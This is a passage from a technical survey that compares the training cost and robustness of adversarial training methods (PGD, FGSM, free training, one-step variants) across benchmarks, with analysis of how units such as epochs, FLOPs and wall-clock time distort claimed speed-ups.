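|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kannan and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 10, targeted | 16/255 in tests | 53 P100 | about 144 | 7,600 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 30, targeted | 16/255 | 128 V100 | 38 | 4,860 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 30, targeted | 16/255 | 128 V100 | 52 | 6,660 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 2, untargeted | 4/255 | 4 P100 | 173.9 | 696 |
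| Shafahi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Free-4, untargeted | 4/255 | 4 P100 | 50.3 | 201 |
| Wong and colleagues, single precision | ResNet-50 | Free-4, untargeted | 2/255 or 4/255 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 52.2 | 209 |
| Wong and colleagues, mixed precision | ResNet-50 | Free-4, untargeted | 2/255 or 4/255 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 38.8 | 155 |
| Wong and colleagues, single precision | ResNet-50 | 1, untargeted | 2/255 or 4/255 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 14.6 | 58 |
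| Wong and colleagues, mixed precision | ResNet-50 | 1, untargeted | 2/255 or 4/255 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 12.1 | 49 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | XCiT-S | 1, untargeted | 4/255 | TPUv3 | not reported | 82 or 134 TPU-hours (estimate) |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | 3, untargeted | 4/255 | 8 A100 | not reported | up to about 3,200 (estimate) |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-g/14 | 2, then 3, untargeted | 4/255 | not reported | not reported | 8,300–33,000 (estimate) |

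Only runs by the same group on the same machine give a fair ratio between methods. In the table's two such comparisons, two-step PGD took 3.5 times as long as Free-4, and Free-4 took 3.2 to 3.6 times as long as FGSM at equal precision. The slower method was more robust in the first comparison and more accurate on clean images in the second, so multiplying the ratios to conclude that FGSM is 11 to 12 times as fast as two-step PGD would ignore these differences.

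The table gives orders of magnitude for planning. A robust ResNet-50 at a bound of 4/255 takes tens to hundreds of GPU-hours, the best 2023 model from Singh's group probably took one thousand to a few thousand, and the record 2024 model took thousands to tens of thousands. The attack explains little of this growth. With three attack steps, adversarial training needs about three times as many operations as standard training, or four times by the K + 1 rule. An 84-pixel image takes about a seventh of the compute of a 224-pixel one, so pre-training the record model on small images saved more compute than removing the attack would have.

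## How the choice of unit changes a claimed speed-up

Two training methods can differ fivefold in hours, threefold in operations and not at all in epochs, and in some units the slower method has the lower count. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) showed such discrepancies between measures for several kinds of neural network and concluded that no single measure is sufficient. The clearest example for adversarial training is a set of CIFAR-10 runs by Wong and colleagues, who published the epochs, time per epoch and total time for three methods on the same network and GPU.

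### Epochs and weight updates

Wong and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 with seven-step PGD, Free-8 and FGSM from a random start. All three methods used mixed precision and a learning rate that rises and then falls, as in their ImageNet runs. Both techniques came from DAWNBench, a competition for training ordinary networks quickly. For each method, they looked for the smallest number of epochs that gave 45% robust accuracy.

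The table gives the result in several units. The epochs and minutes are the published figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Unit | Seven-step PGD | Free-8 | FGSM | PGD ÷ FGSM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Epochs | 10 | 80 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Passes through the data | 10 | 10 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Weight updates | 3,910 | 31,280 | 5,865 | 0.7 |
| Gradient computations per image | 80 | 80 | 30 | 2.7 |
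| Operations per image, in forward passes, if the attack skips weight gradients | 170 | 240 | 75 | 2.3 |
| Operations per image, in forward passes, if it computes them | 240 | 240 | 90 | 2.7 |
| Minutes | 17.49 | 17.44 | 6.34 | 2.8 |

PGD training took fewer epochs than FGSM training but 2.8 times as much time. An epoch of FGSM training needs as many gradient computations as two standard epochs, and an epoch of seven-step PGD needs as many as eight. Free-8 looks by far the slowest when measured in epochs because Wong and colleagues count every repeat of a batch, so its 80 epochs are only ten passes through the data.

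Matching the number of weight updates does not make a comparison fair. Shafahi and colleagues gave free-m training as many updates as standard training and compared it with a PGD network trained on a similarly long schedule. Free-8 was 6.9 times as fast as PGD, which is the lower end of their claim that free training can be 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. The upper end matches a count of passes for the 30-step ImageNet attack, not a timed run.

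With the fast recipe, PGD reached 45% in an eighth as many updates as Free-8, and the two methods took the same time. Each PGD update takes eight times as much computation, but the network learns more from it. The factor of 6.9 therefore depended on a long schedule that PGD probably did not need for this level of robustness.

Dehghani and colleagues make the general point that researchers can manipulate the number of training steps arbitrarily, for example by using an optimiser that takes several trial steps for each one it counts. They also reject claims that a method nearly matches another with far less computation when nobody has tried to make the slower method train quickly.

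### Gradient computations

The running times in the table are almost exactly proportional to the number of gradient computations. One gradient computation for all 50,000 images took 13.1 seconds in the PGD and Free-8 runs and 12.7 seconds in the FGSM runs. An attack step therefore took about as long as a full training step, which suggests that the attack code computed the weight gradients at every step and discarded them.

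If so, the tie between PGD and Free-8 depends on how the programmer wrote the attack. If skipping the unused gradients shortened the runs in proportion to the operations saved, PGD would take 12.4 minutes and FGSM 5.3, while Free-8 would still take 17.4. PGD and Free-8 would still tie on the number of gradient computations.

Second-order terms are also counted as ordinary gradients, so a gradient penalty has the same count as FGSM even though it takes about 20% more operations in code that skips the unused weight gradients.

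Friendly Adversarial Training uses a still narrower count, covering only the backward passes that generate the attacks. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stop the PGD attack on each image soon after the network first misclassifies it. A setting called τ fixes how many more steps the attack takes after that point. They argue that the method is computationally efficient because it needs fewer backward passes. To measure this, they trained three networks for 100 epochs with a maximum of ten attack steps and recorded the average number of backward passes per image in each epoch.

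The average was lowest when the attack stopped at the first misclassification. It rose during training, because a more robust network is harder to fool, and more sharply after epochs 60 and 90, when the learning rate dropped. The saving is therefore largest at the start of training, and a figure from the first few epochs would overstate the saving over the whole run.

Backward passes in the attack are only part of the computation in a training step. Suppose every attack stopped early, after four steps on average. Before each step, the program runs a forward pass to check the predicted label. Efficient code can reuse that pass to compute the gradient, except at the final check, which ends the attack. The table assumes the attack skips the weight gradients.

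| What one counts, per image and update | Ten-step PGD | Stopped after four steps | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backward passes in the attack | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Backward passes including the weight update | 11 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Operations, in forward passes | 23 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Operations, if each check runs its own forward pass | 23 | 16 | 1.4 |

A 2.5-fold reduction in backward passes could be as little as a 1.4-fold reduction in operations. The reduction in time could be even smaller if the GPU is underused.

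Stopping early does not seem to have made the networks less robust. A WideResNet-32-10 trained with Friendly Adversarial Training reached 46.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, and its clean accuracy was two points higher. Zhang and colleagues took the 45.8% from earlier work instead of retraining the network, so this is not a controlled comparison. Their best result with this architecture, 49.9%, came from training with a bound of 16/255, but they counted passes for training at 8/255.

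### Operations, time and memory

A FLOP count includes the extra forward passes and the second-order terms. But "FLOP" has no universal definition, as *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes, and researchers can also disagree about which passes to include.

For example, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the TRADES loss raises the operations per epoch over plain PGD training on a WideResNet-28-10 by a factor of 1.3 for a one-step attack and 1.08 for a ten-step attack. It attributes the increase to one additional forward pass. The count by Bartoldson and colleagues implies larger factors, 1.8 and 1.17, because it also includes the backward pass through the clean images. Their ten-step total is the safer figure because it comes from a FLOP counter. If a paper reports only the number of attack steps, readers cannot see the difference in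 compute between TRADES and plain PGD.

Even an accurate FLOP count gives little information about memory traffic or idle hardware. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported operations, time and memory together for language models that classify text. Their baseline, latent adversarial training, runs an eight-step PGD attack on values inside the network instead of on the input, then updates all the weights. Their method computes the attack on a smaller, pruned copy of the model and trains only a small added module. They estimated the operations from a formula and measured time and memory on H200 GPUs.

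| Reduction compared with latent adversarial training | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operations | 31.5% | 41% |
| Time per step | 31.8% | 12.7% |
| Peak memory | 56.6% | 73.8% |
| Trained parameters | 99.98% | 99.99% |

For Pythia, the reduction in operations closely matched the time saved. For Qwen it did not, because the GPU completed about a third fewer operations per second with the new method than with the baseline. He et al. attribute this to fixed overheads such as launching operations, synchronising and moving data in memory. A paper on the Qwen model could accurately report a speed-up of 1.7 times in operations or 1.14 times in hours.

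The number of trained parameters is the least useful of the four measures for estimating computation. He and colleagues also tested continuous adversarial training, which attacks the model's input representation. On Qwen, it trained less than 1% as many parameters as the baseline but took 14% more operations and 33% more time, because the attack still runs through the whole model. Its peak memory was 9% lower, so which of the two methods is better depends on whether the user is short of time or memory.

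The savings also came with some loss of robustness. A gradient-based attack succeeded against the Qwen model 26% of the time with the new method and 10% with the baseline. For Pythia, the rates were 33% and 14%. The reductions in the table do not account for this loss.

### Wall-clock time and the 408-fold gap

Running time determines how long researchers wait and, on rented hardware, how much they pay. But it covers everything in the run, so a ratio of two running times can reflect differences in the network, schedule, numerical precision and code as well as the attack. Some of these differences can be separated using the main results of Wong and colleagues.

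| Method | Recipe and network | Epochs | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven-step PGD | original | 205 | 4,965.71 | 87.30% | 45.80%* |
| Seven-step PGD | fast | 40 | 68.8 | 82.46% | 50.69% |
| Free-8 | original | 205 | 785 | 85.96% | 46.33%* |
| Free-8 | fast | 96 | 20.91 | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| FGSM, random start | fast | 30 | 12.17 | 83.81% | 46.06% |

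The accuracies with an asterisk come from the original papers, which used weaker test attacks. The others were measured against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The FGSM row uses a step size of 10/255, which gave the best result.

Training time falls by a factor of 408 from the first row to the last. The two PGD rows use the same seven-step attack, so the factor of 72 between them comes from other changes. Replacing PGD with FGSM under the fast recipe accounts for the remaining factor of 5.7.

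Each of these factors has two parts:

| Change | Effect on epochs | Effect on time per epoch | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original to fast recipe and network, both with PGD | 5.1 | 14 | 72 |
| PGD to FGSM, both with the fast recipe | 1.3 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

The factor of 14 combines the effects of a smaller network, mixed precision and different code. It doesn't reflect a faster GPU, because Wong and colleagues timed the original PGD code on their own machine. Most of the speed-up probably comes from the smaller network. The original WideResNet needs about 6.6 billion multiplications per image in a forward pass, while a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 needs about 0.56 billion, based on adding up its layers, which is a factor of 12. The smaller network may use the GPU less fully, however, in which case precision and code explain more of the speed-up than this ratio suggests.

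The 4.2-fold speed-up is close to the eight-to-two ratio of gradient computations. The attack therefore accounts for about a fourfold saving in time out of 408. The rest of the 5.7-fold speed-up comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 40.

Even the factor of 5.7 does not measure a saving at equal robustness, because PGD reached 50.69% robust accuracy and FGSM reached 46.06%. The smaller PGD network had higher robust accuracy than the original one, even though it was tested against a stronger attack, but its clean accuracy was nearly five points lower.

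The speed-up over free training shrinks even more when both methods use the fast recipe. In their abstract, Wong and colleagues compare six minutes for FGSM with ten hours for earlier free training, a factor of 100. With the fast recipe, Free-8 took 20.91 minutes and FGSM took 12.17, a factor of 1.7, and their robust accuracies were almost equal. FGSM's clean accuracy was also 5.4 points higher, so there is still good reason to prefer it.

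Wong and colleagues disclosed all of this. They said that standard techniques for fast training carry over to adversarial training and benefit all three methods. They also ran PGD and Free-8 with the fast recipe and reported that the two then took comparable amounts of time. Those runs are needed to separate the recipe's contribution to the 408-fold gap from the method's. A researcher who had been using the original code would still have seen training time fall from 83 hours to 12 minutes.

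It is harder to defend their claim that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD and an order of magnitude more efficient. Their MNIST results partly support it, with robust accuracy of 88.8% for FGSM and 89.9% for PGD at a large bound. On CIFAR-10, under the same recipe, FGSM was 5.7 times as fast as PGD, but its robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower.

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, propose using reference system time to remove hardware differences from timings. It is the time per training step on an agreed reference machine, multiplied by the number of steps in the run, wherever that run took place. Wong and colleagues did much the same when they timed the original PGD code on their own GPU. The method would not remove the other differences behind the factor of 14, because a smaller network or lower precision also shortens each step on the reference machine.

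### Fixed accuracy or fixed budget

One can reasonably compare training methods by fixing a target accuracy and measuring the computation each method needs to reach it, which suits someone who needs a certain level of robustness. Someone with a set number of GPU-hours can instead fix the computation and compare the final accuracies.

In either design, every run needs a learning-rate schedule that finishes when the run does, because a network usually reaches its best accuracy only after the learning rate has fallen to its final value. Kaddour and colleagues describe a common mistake in which researchers set two methods to train for the same number of steps, then compare them when the faster one finishes. The slower method is still partway through its schedule, so its accuracy is lower than it would be if its schedule had been set to end at that point.

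Wong and colleagues avoided this mistake when they searched for the time each method took to reach 45%. They trained each method many times with different numbers of epochs, giving each run its own complete schedule. They averaged three runs at each length and tuned the maximum learning rate separately for each method. The resulting times of 17.49, 17.44 and 6.34 minutes are therefore better evidence than the 100-fold headline figure.

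Those times are valid only for a target of 45%. Dehghani and colleagues warn that a method that reaches one level of accuracy sooner may reach a slightly higher level later, or never. The same three methods illustrate this:

| Comparison | Seven-step PGD | Free-8 | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to 45% robust accuracy | 17.49 min | 17.44 min | 6.34 min |
| Robust accuracy after about 12 minutes | probably below 45% (7 epochs) | probably below 45% (56 epochs) | 46.06% |
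| Best result with the fast recipe | 50.69% in 68.8 min | 46.18% in 20.91 min | 46.06% in 12.17 min |

The 45% in the second row is an inference from the smallest number of epochs each method needed.

FGSM is the best of the three with a target of 45% or a budget of 12 minutes. Only PGD reached a target of 50% in these runs. With a budget of 69 minutes, FGSM would have to gain 4.6 points from a run more than five times as long to match PGD. Wong and colleagues report that some schedules and numbers of epochs make catastrophic overfitting more likely, so this gain is far from certain.

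A small change in the target also affects the comparison between FGSM and Free-8. FGSM was 2.8 times as fast at 45% but only 1.7 times as fast at about 46%. FGSM needed twice as many epochs to reach the higher target, while Free-8 needed only a fifth more. The 1.7 figure is rougher because Wong and colleagues did not search for the shortest run that reached 46%.

Easy targets can also favour settings that make a model stop improving early. Dehghani and colleagues show this with a large ResNet trained on 300 million images. Lowering the learning rate early made its accuracy rise faster at first but left it significantly lower at the end. Weakening weight decay, which discourages large weights, had a similar effect.

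The choice of budget matters just as much. Kaddour and colleagues tested several methods for faster training of language models with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. One of them, layer stacking, starts with a small model and repeatedly doubles its depth by copying the layers. For the T5 language model, they report these scores on a set of instruction-following tasks:

| Budget | Ordinary training | Layer stacking |
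|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 |

Layer stacking was clearly better after six hours and slightly worse after 24, so a paper with only one of these budgets would have reported either a large improvement or none. Testing several budgets takes more computation, but it shows where the ranking changes.

Wong and colleagues also compared Free-3 with FGSM on ImageNet at a fixed compute budget. They trained a ResNet-50 with Free-3 for 30 epochs, which takes about as much computation as 15 epochs of FGSM, and used the same fast techniques as in their FGSM run. At a bound of 4/255, Free-3 reached 27.8% robust accuracy and FGSM reached 30.2%. With only 15 epochs, or half the computation, Free-3 reached 22.3%.

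FGSM therefore did better with the same amount of computation, although the much longer Free-4 run had been slightly more robust. However, only FGSM had a recipe designed for that budget. Wong and colleagues caution that they had not tuned the fast techniques for free training, which might do better with more epochs.

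## Comparisons under one shared training recipe

Most of the 408-fold gap in training time between the original seven-step run and FGSM came from differences in the network, schedule and code rather than the attack. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) removes those differences by training two versions of PGD and 19 faster methods on CIFAR-10 with one network and one recipe. It concludes that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD with substantially less compute. This holds for one of the PGD versions but not quite for the other.

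### One codebase and one recipe

Pan and Yao rewrote every method in a single program, so they all load data, update weights and run tests the same way. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Every run lasted 100 epochs with batches of 128 and the same learning-rate schedule. They used no extra or generated images.

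The recipe also includes label smoothing, which trains the network to assign the correct label a probability below 1, and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. The averaged network is the one evaluated. With the decay rate of 0.9995 that Pan and Yao chose, the average mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five CIFAR epochs.

They set aside 1,000 training images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) and kept the version of each network that did best on them against ten-step PGD. They trained each method three times with different random seeds and recorded accuracy under several attacks, GPU time and peak memory. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 averages.

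| Method | Time (s) | Peak memory (GB) | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 6,954 | 1.30 | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 1.39 | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% |
| NU-AT | 2,937 | 1.90 | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 1.40 | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 | 2.54 | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 | 1.95 | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64% |
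| GradAlign | 5,612 | 2.01 | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% |
| FGSM, random start | 1,902 | 1.39 | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% |

The last six methods all attack with one step and try to prevent catastrophic overfitting in different ways. NU-AT penalises the network when its outputs are inconsistent for inputs close to an image, and GradAlign penalises it when its gradients change direction between such inputs. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradients of earlier iterations. LIET tries to remove label information from training, and FGSM-RS-CS aims for smoother convergence.

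### How much the baseline matters

Plain PGD and PGD with weight averaging differ by 6.2 points in accuracy under AutoAttack and by 1% in training time. Of the 19 faster methods, 14 beat plain PGD by at least a point, but none beats PGD with weight averaging.

The fair baseline for the faster methods is probably PGD with weight averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, but they also list PGD without it. Judging by peak memory, plain PGD was probably the only method that ran without averaging. On CIFAR-10 it used 1.30 GB, while every other method used at least 1.39 GB, including FGSM, whose shorter attack should need no more memory than PGD. A gap of 0.08 or 0.09 GB also appears on the other two datasets, and it is about the size of one or two extra copies of the network's weights. The faster methods' lead over plain PGD is therefore probably due in part to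 averaging. How much is unknown, because Pan and Yao list no faster method without it.

The plain PGD result also looks weak compared with results elsewhere. Wong and colleagues' 40-epoch PGD run on a similar network reached 50.69% against a 50-step attack with ten restarts, while Pan and Yao's plain PGD network reached 46.31% against a 50-step attack after 100 epochs. Its high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy look like robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robustness on test images late in a long run. Picking the best checkpoint should have limited that loss, so something besides the missing average may have lowered the network's robust accuracy.

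NU-AT is the best one-step method on CIFAR-10. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 0.39 points below the averaged baseline's, and it trains in 42% of the time. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.14 points for the accuracy difference, so the shortfall is probably real, but it is only about 39 of the 10,000 test images. Few people would think those images worth another 4,090 seconds of training. NU-AT's clean accuracy is also 1.4 points lower, which AutoAttack accuracy alone would not show.

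### The choice of test attack

LIET beats averaged PGD by 1.8 points under a 50-step PGD attack but trails it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack. FGSM-PGI and NU-AT show the same reversal. Anyone who tested these networks only with PGD attacks would have concluded that one-step training surpasses multi-step training.

That makes some other recent claims hard to judge. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a one-step method called DDG beats two multi-step methods, MART and LAS-AWP, on CIFAR-10 with about a tenth of the computation. DDG reached 59.33% against 50-step PGD, while LAS-AWP, the better of the two multi-step methods, reached 56.37% against the easier ten-step PGD. This three-point lead is larger than the ones that disappeared in the benchmark, but it was still measured with PGD. The claimed saving in computation is also larger than the extra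 attack steps alone would explain. With equal epochs, ten-step training takes 5.5 times as many gradient computations as one-step training and 4.6 times as many operations. A factor of ten matches the ratio of attack steps, which suggests that only those steps were counted, unless the multi-step methods did a lot of additional work.

Choosing checkpoints with PGD can cause a related problem, because the final checkpoint may be more robust to other attacks than the one that did best against PGD. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) therefore tested both when it compared fast and multi-step methods over 110 epochs. Pan and Yao selected checkpoints by ten-step PGD only. This probably did little harm for most of their methods, but SSAT scored 52.40% under that attack and 38.33% under AutoAttack. With a 14-point gap, ten-step PGD is a poor guide to which SSAT checkpoint is the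 most robust.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

| Dataset | Method | Time (s) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 6,724 | 59.11% | 21.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD with weight averaging | 7,015 | 57.62% | 26.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | LIET | 2,344 | 50.47% | 26.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-PGI | 2,657 | 56.61% | 26.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-RS-CS | 1,878 | 54.79% | 26.20% |
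| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 28,575 | 51.37% | 17.04% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD with weight averaging | 28,573 | 48.07% | 19.77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LIET | 11,463 | 44.80% | 19.88% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM-PGI | 11,200 | 47.89% | 19.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | N-FGSM | 8,163 | 47.50% | 18.79% |

LIET is the most robust of the faster methods on both datasets. On CIFAR-100 it trails averaged PGD by 0.26 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, which is weak evidence of a gap with only three runs each. On Tiny-ImageNet it leads by 0.11 points, which is no larger than the standard error, so the two methods are tied there, although Pan and Yao describe LIET as surpassing PGD. Comparing the best of 18 or 19 candidates with a single baseline also slightly favors the faster methods.

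LIET compares less well on clean accuracy, where it scores 7.2 points below averaged PGD on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 points below it on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI seems to offer the better trade-off on CIFAR-100, where it loses 0.6 points of robust accuracy and 1.0 point of clean accuracy but trains 2.6 times as fast as PGD.

Pan and Yao say that the rankings broadly carry over from one dataset to the next, and LIET and FGSM-PGI stay near the top. NU-AT is an exception. It is the best of the faster methods on CIFAR-10 but has the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of all the methods on the two harder datasets (14.41% and 10.20%), one of which is Tiny-ImageNet.

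### Measured times and the counting rules

Averaged PGD took 3.7 times as long as FGSM with a random start on CIFAR-10, 3.4 times as long on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao do not state how many steps their PGD attack takes during training, so predicting these ratios requires guessing the number. For ten steps, the usual number in recent work, the predicted ratio is 5.5 when counting gradient computations and 4.6 when counting operations. For seven steps, the predicted ratios are 4.0 and 3.4.

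The timings are consistent with either ten or seven attack steps. If training time is a fixed part plus an equal part for every attack step, each attack step took 0.43 times as long as a standard training step on CIFAR-10 if there were ten, or 0.81 times as long if there were seven. Both values are within the range of earlier timed runs. If the recorded times include the regular validation, it may also have lowered the ratio of multi-step to FGSM training time, because a ten-step attack on 1,000 images after every epoch would add about 9% to the operations of FGSM training but only 2% to those of ten-step training.

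The training times also suggest that the GPU was far from fully used on CIFAR. A Tiny-ImageNet run processes twice as many images, each with four times as many pixels, so it needs roughly eight times as many operations. Yet FGSM and PGD both took only about four times as long as on CIFAR, assuming that Pan and Yao used the same GPU throughout. So ratios of CIFAR times on such a small network are only a rough guide to what a larger network would need.

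Unlike the other one-step methods, GradAlign trains almost as slowly as PGD. Its penalty compares the pixel gradient at an image with the one at a random nearby point, and both gradients have to be differentiated. As with other gradient penalties, this takes the equivalent of six forward passes per gradient, or 12 for the pair. The ordinary weight update adds three. If the attack reuses one of the two gradients, the total is 15 forward passes, three times the five that FGSM needs. This is close to the measured ratio on CIFAR-10, where GradAlign took 2.8 to 3.0 times as long as the two plain versions of FGSM.

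This does not hold on Tiny-ImageNet, where GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, 4.4 times as long as FGSM and 26% longer than PGD. FGSM and PGD probably gained more from fuller use of the GPU than GradAlign's second-order computation did. Pan and Yao instead attribute the result to the larger images, but image size changes each method's operation count by about the same factor.

They also write that the advantage of fast methods over PGD narrows on Tiny-ImageNet because training times are longer in absolute terms. Longer times alone cannot change a ratio, and the ratio of PGD's training time to plain FGSM's hardly changed. The advantage shrank for the methods that do extra work per update. FGSM-RS-CS, for example, was 3.9 times as fast as averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 but 2.9 times as fast on Tiny-ImageNet.

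### Memory as a cost

Some one-step methods save time by using more memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, memory use peaked at 13.84 GB for FGSM-PCO, 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI and 21.21 GB for FGSM-MEP-CS, compared with 4.56 GB for both plain FGSM and averaged PGD. A 16 GB graphics card could therefore run averaged PGD, which is slower, but not FGSM-PGI or FGSM-MEP-CS without changes to the code.

These methods use the extra memory to store information about past attacks on every training image. A perturbation has as many values as its image, so at four bytes per value, storing one per training image takes about 0.6 GB on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 GB on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI used 1.15 GB more than FGSM on CIFAR-10, equivalent to about two perturbations per image, and 14.0 GB more on Tiny-ImageNet, equivalent to about three.

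This part of the memory grows with the dataset, so a smaller batch would not reduce it. For the 1.28 million images of full ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, one set of perturbations would take about 770 GB. A program could store the perturbations with fewer bits, or keep them in ordinary memory or on disk, but moving them back and forth would take time that the benchmark's timings do not include.

LIET and the FGSM-UAP family, whose attacks start from a perturbation shared by many images, used at most 4.61 GB on Tiny-ImageNet. LIET was slightly more robust than FGSM-PGI on that dataset and took only 2% longer, so storing a perturbation for each image does not seem necessary. NU-AT has a different kind of overhead. Its 6.58 GB is consistent with keeping the intermediate values for clean and attacked images in memory at once, as TRADES does, and smaller batches reduce that part of the memory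 use.

### What one recipe for all leaves open

Training every method with one shared recipe shows which does best under that recipe, but it may not be the best recipe for each method. The fixed 100 epochs are probably the biggest problem for comparing training times. Averaged PGD could have completed 37 epochs in the 2,605 seconds that LIET took, and in the runs of Wong and colleagues, PGD needed fewer epochs than FGSM to reach the same robustness. A 37-epoch PGD run with its own complete learning-rate schedule might therefore come close to LIET in the same time. The benchmark did not include such a run, so the speed-up of 2.7 at nearly equal robustness is best read as an upper estimate.

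Weight averaging and label smoothing can favour some methods even when every method gets them, though Pan and Yao regard them as "orthogonal improvements" that favour none for that reason. Averaging can help a method that overfits late in training more than one that doesn't, and label smoothing as strong as 0.4 may suit some losses better than others. NU-AT's poor results with 100 and 200 classes could likewise come from a flaw in the method or from a penalty set for ten classes.

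Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET and FGSM-UAP, as their reference list shows. If they designed those methods with a similar recipe, the methods' settings already fit the benchmark, while those of other groups' methods may not. They have published the code and configuration files, so others can test this by changing the recipe.

The networks are also small. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, compared with 267 million for the WideResNet-70-16 that set the record in 2023. A method that prevents catastrophic overfitting in ResNet-18 may not prevent it in a network that large.

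### More datasets and two-step PGD

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on more varied data. It introduces a one-step method, also called SORA, that adjusts the size of the attack step to how sharply the loss surface curves, and compares it with other fast methods, TRADES, and PGD with two and ten steps. The datasets are the usual ones plus two collections of small medical images, PathMNIST (colon tissue) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells). Training used three random seeds and a bound of 8/255. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

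| Dataset and network | Best one-step method | Two-step PGD | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 35.54% (SORA) | 40.84% | 50.70% |
| PathMNIST, ResNet-18 | 38.94% (SORA) | 42.36% | 48.41% |
| PathMNIST, WideResNet-28 | 31.73% (SORA) | 38.68% | 49.47% |
| PathMNIST, SENet-18 | 39.88% (ELLE) | 43.50% | 46.98% |
| TissueMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 48.15% (N-FGSM) | 46.75% | 48.56% |
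| TissueMNIST, ResNet-18 | 48.40% (N-FGSM) | 47.15% | 48.66% |
| TissueMNIST, SENet-18 | 48.56% (N-FGSM) | 47.43% | 48.76% |

The TissueMNIST results agree with the benchmark, since the best one-step method comes within half a point of ten-step PGD. On PathMNIST, the best one-step method falls 7 to 18 points short, with the largest gap for the WideResNet. N-FGSM, which nearly matched PGD on TissueMNIST, fell to 1.90% on PathMNIST with PreActResNet-18. A user could not have predicted this from the CIFAR or Tiny-ImageNet results. Whether one-step training nearly matches multi-step training therefore seems to depend on the dataset, and three related sets of everyday photographs are too few to generalise from.

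Teymourian and colleagues also ran into problems with a fixed recipe. On PathMNIST, TRADES scored 18.64% on two of the networks, both on clean images and under every attack, which suggests that each network put every image in the same class. TRADES can learn the task, since it reached 48.28% on PreActResNet-18. They also had to leave some methods out on larger combinations of network and dataset because they needed too much memory.

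Two-step PGD is missing from the FastAT Benchmark, and these results suggest that it belongs there. It needs 1.5 times as many gradient computations as a one-step method, or 1.4 times as many operations. NU-AT and LIET each add about the same extra time to plain FGSM. On PathMNIST, two-step PGD was more robust than every one-step method on all four networks in the table, and also on a small vision transformer, where it reached 43.09% and SORA reached 25.74%. On TissueMNIST, it was 1.1 to 1.4 points less robust than N-FGSM. For a new dataset where the one-step methods are untested, two-step PGD looks like the safer use of that extra time.

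## Tuning, failed runs and evaluation as hidden costs

The training time in a paper usually covers only the final run, after the researchers have chosen the settings. The earlier trial runs also use adversarial training, so the slowdown factor applies to the whole search. Fifty trials with a ten-step attack take as many gradient computations as 550 standard runs of the same length. A one-step attack reduces the compute per trial, but some one-step methods work only in a narrow range of settings, and some collapse with some random seeds but not others.

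### Expected total cost

Suppose a team tries n settings and trains each one with s random seeds. A training run costs c and a test costs v, both in units of one standard run. A fraction p of the runs fail, and the team has to repeat them. If failures are independent and the team notices them only in the test, each usable run takes 1 / (1 − p) attempts on average:

> expected total = n × s × (c + v) / (1 − p)

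The table applies this to a hypothetical one-step method with c = 2 and to ten-step PGD with c = 11. It excludes testing and uses one seed per setting.

| Hypothetical case | One-step method | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run each | 2 | 11 |
| Five trials for the one-step method, one for PGD | 10 | 11 |
| The same, but one in five one-step runs fails | 12.5 | 11 |
| Five trials each, no failures | 10 | 55 |

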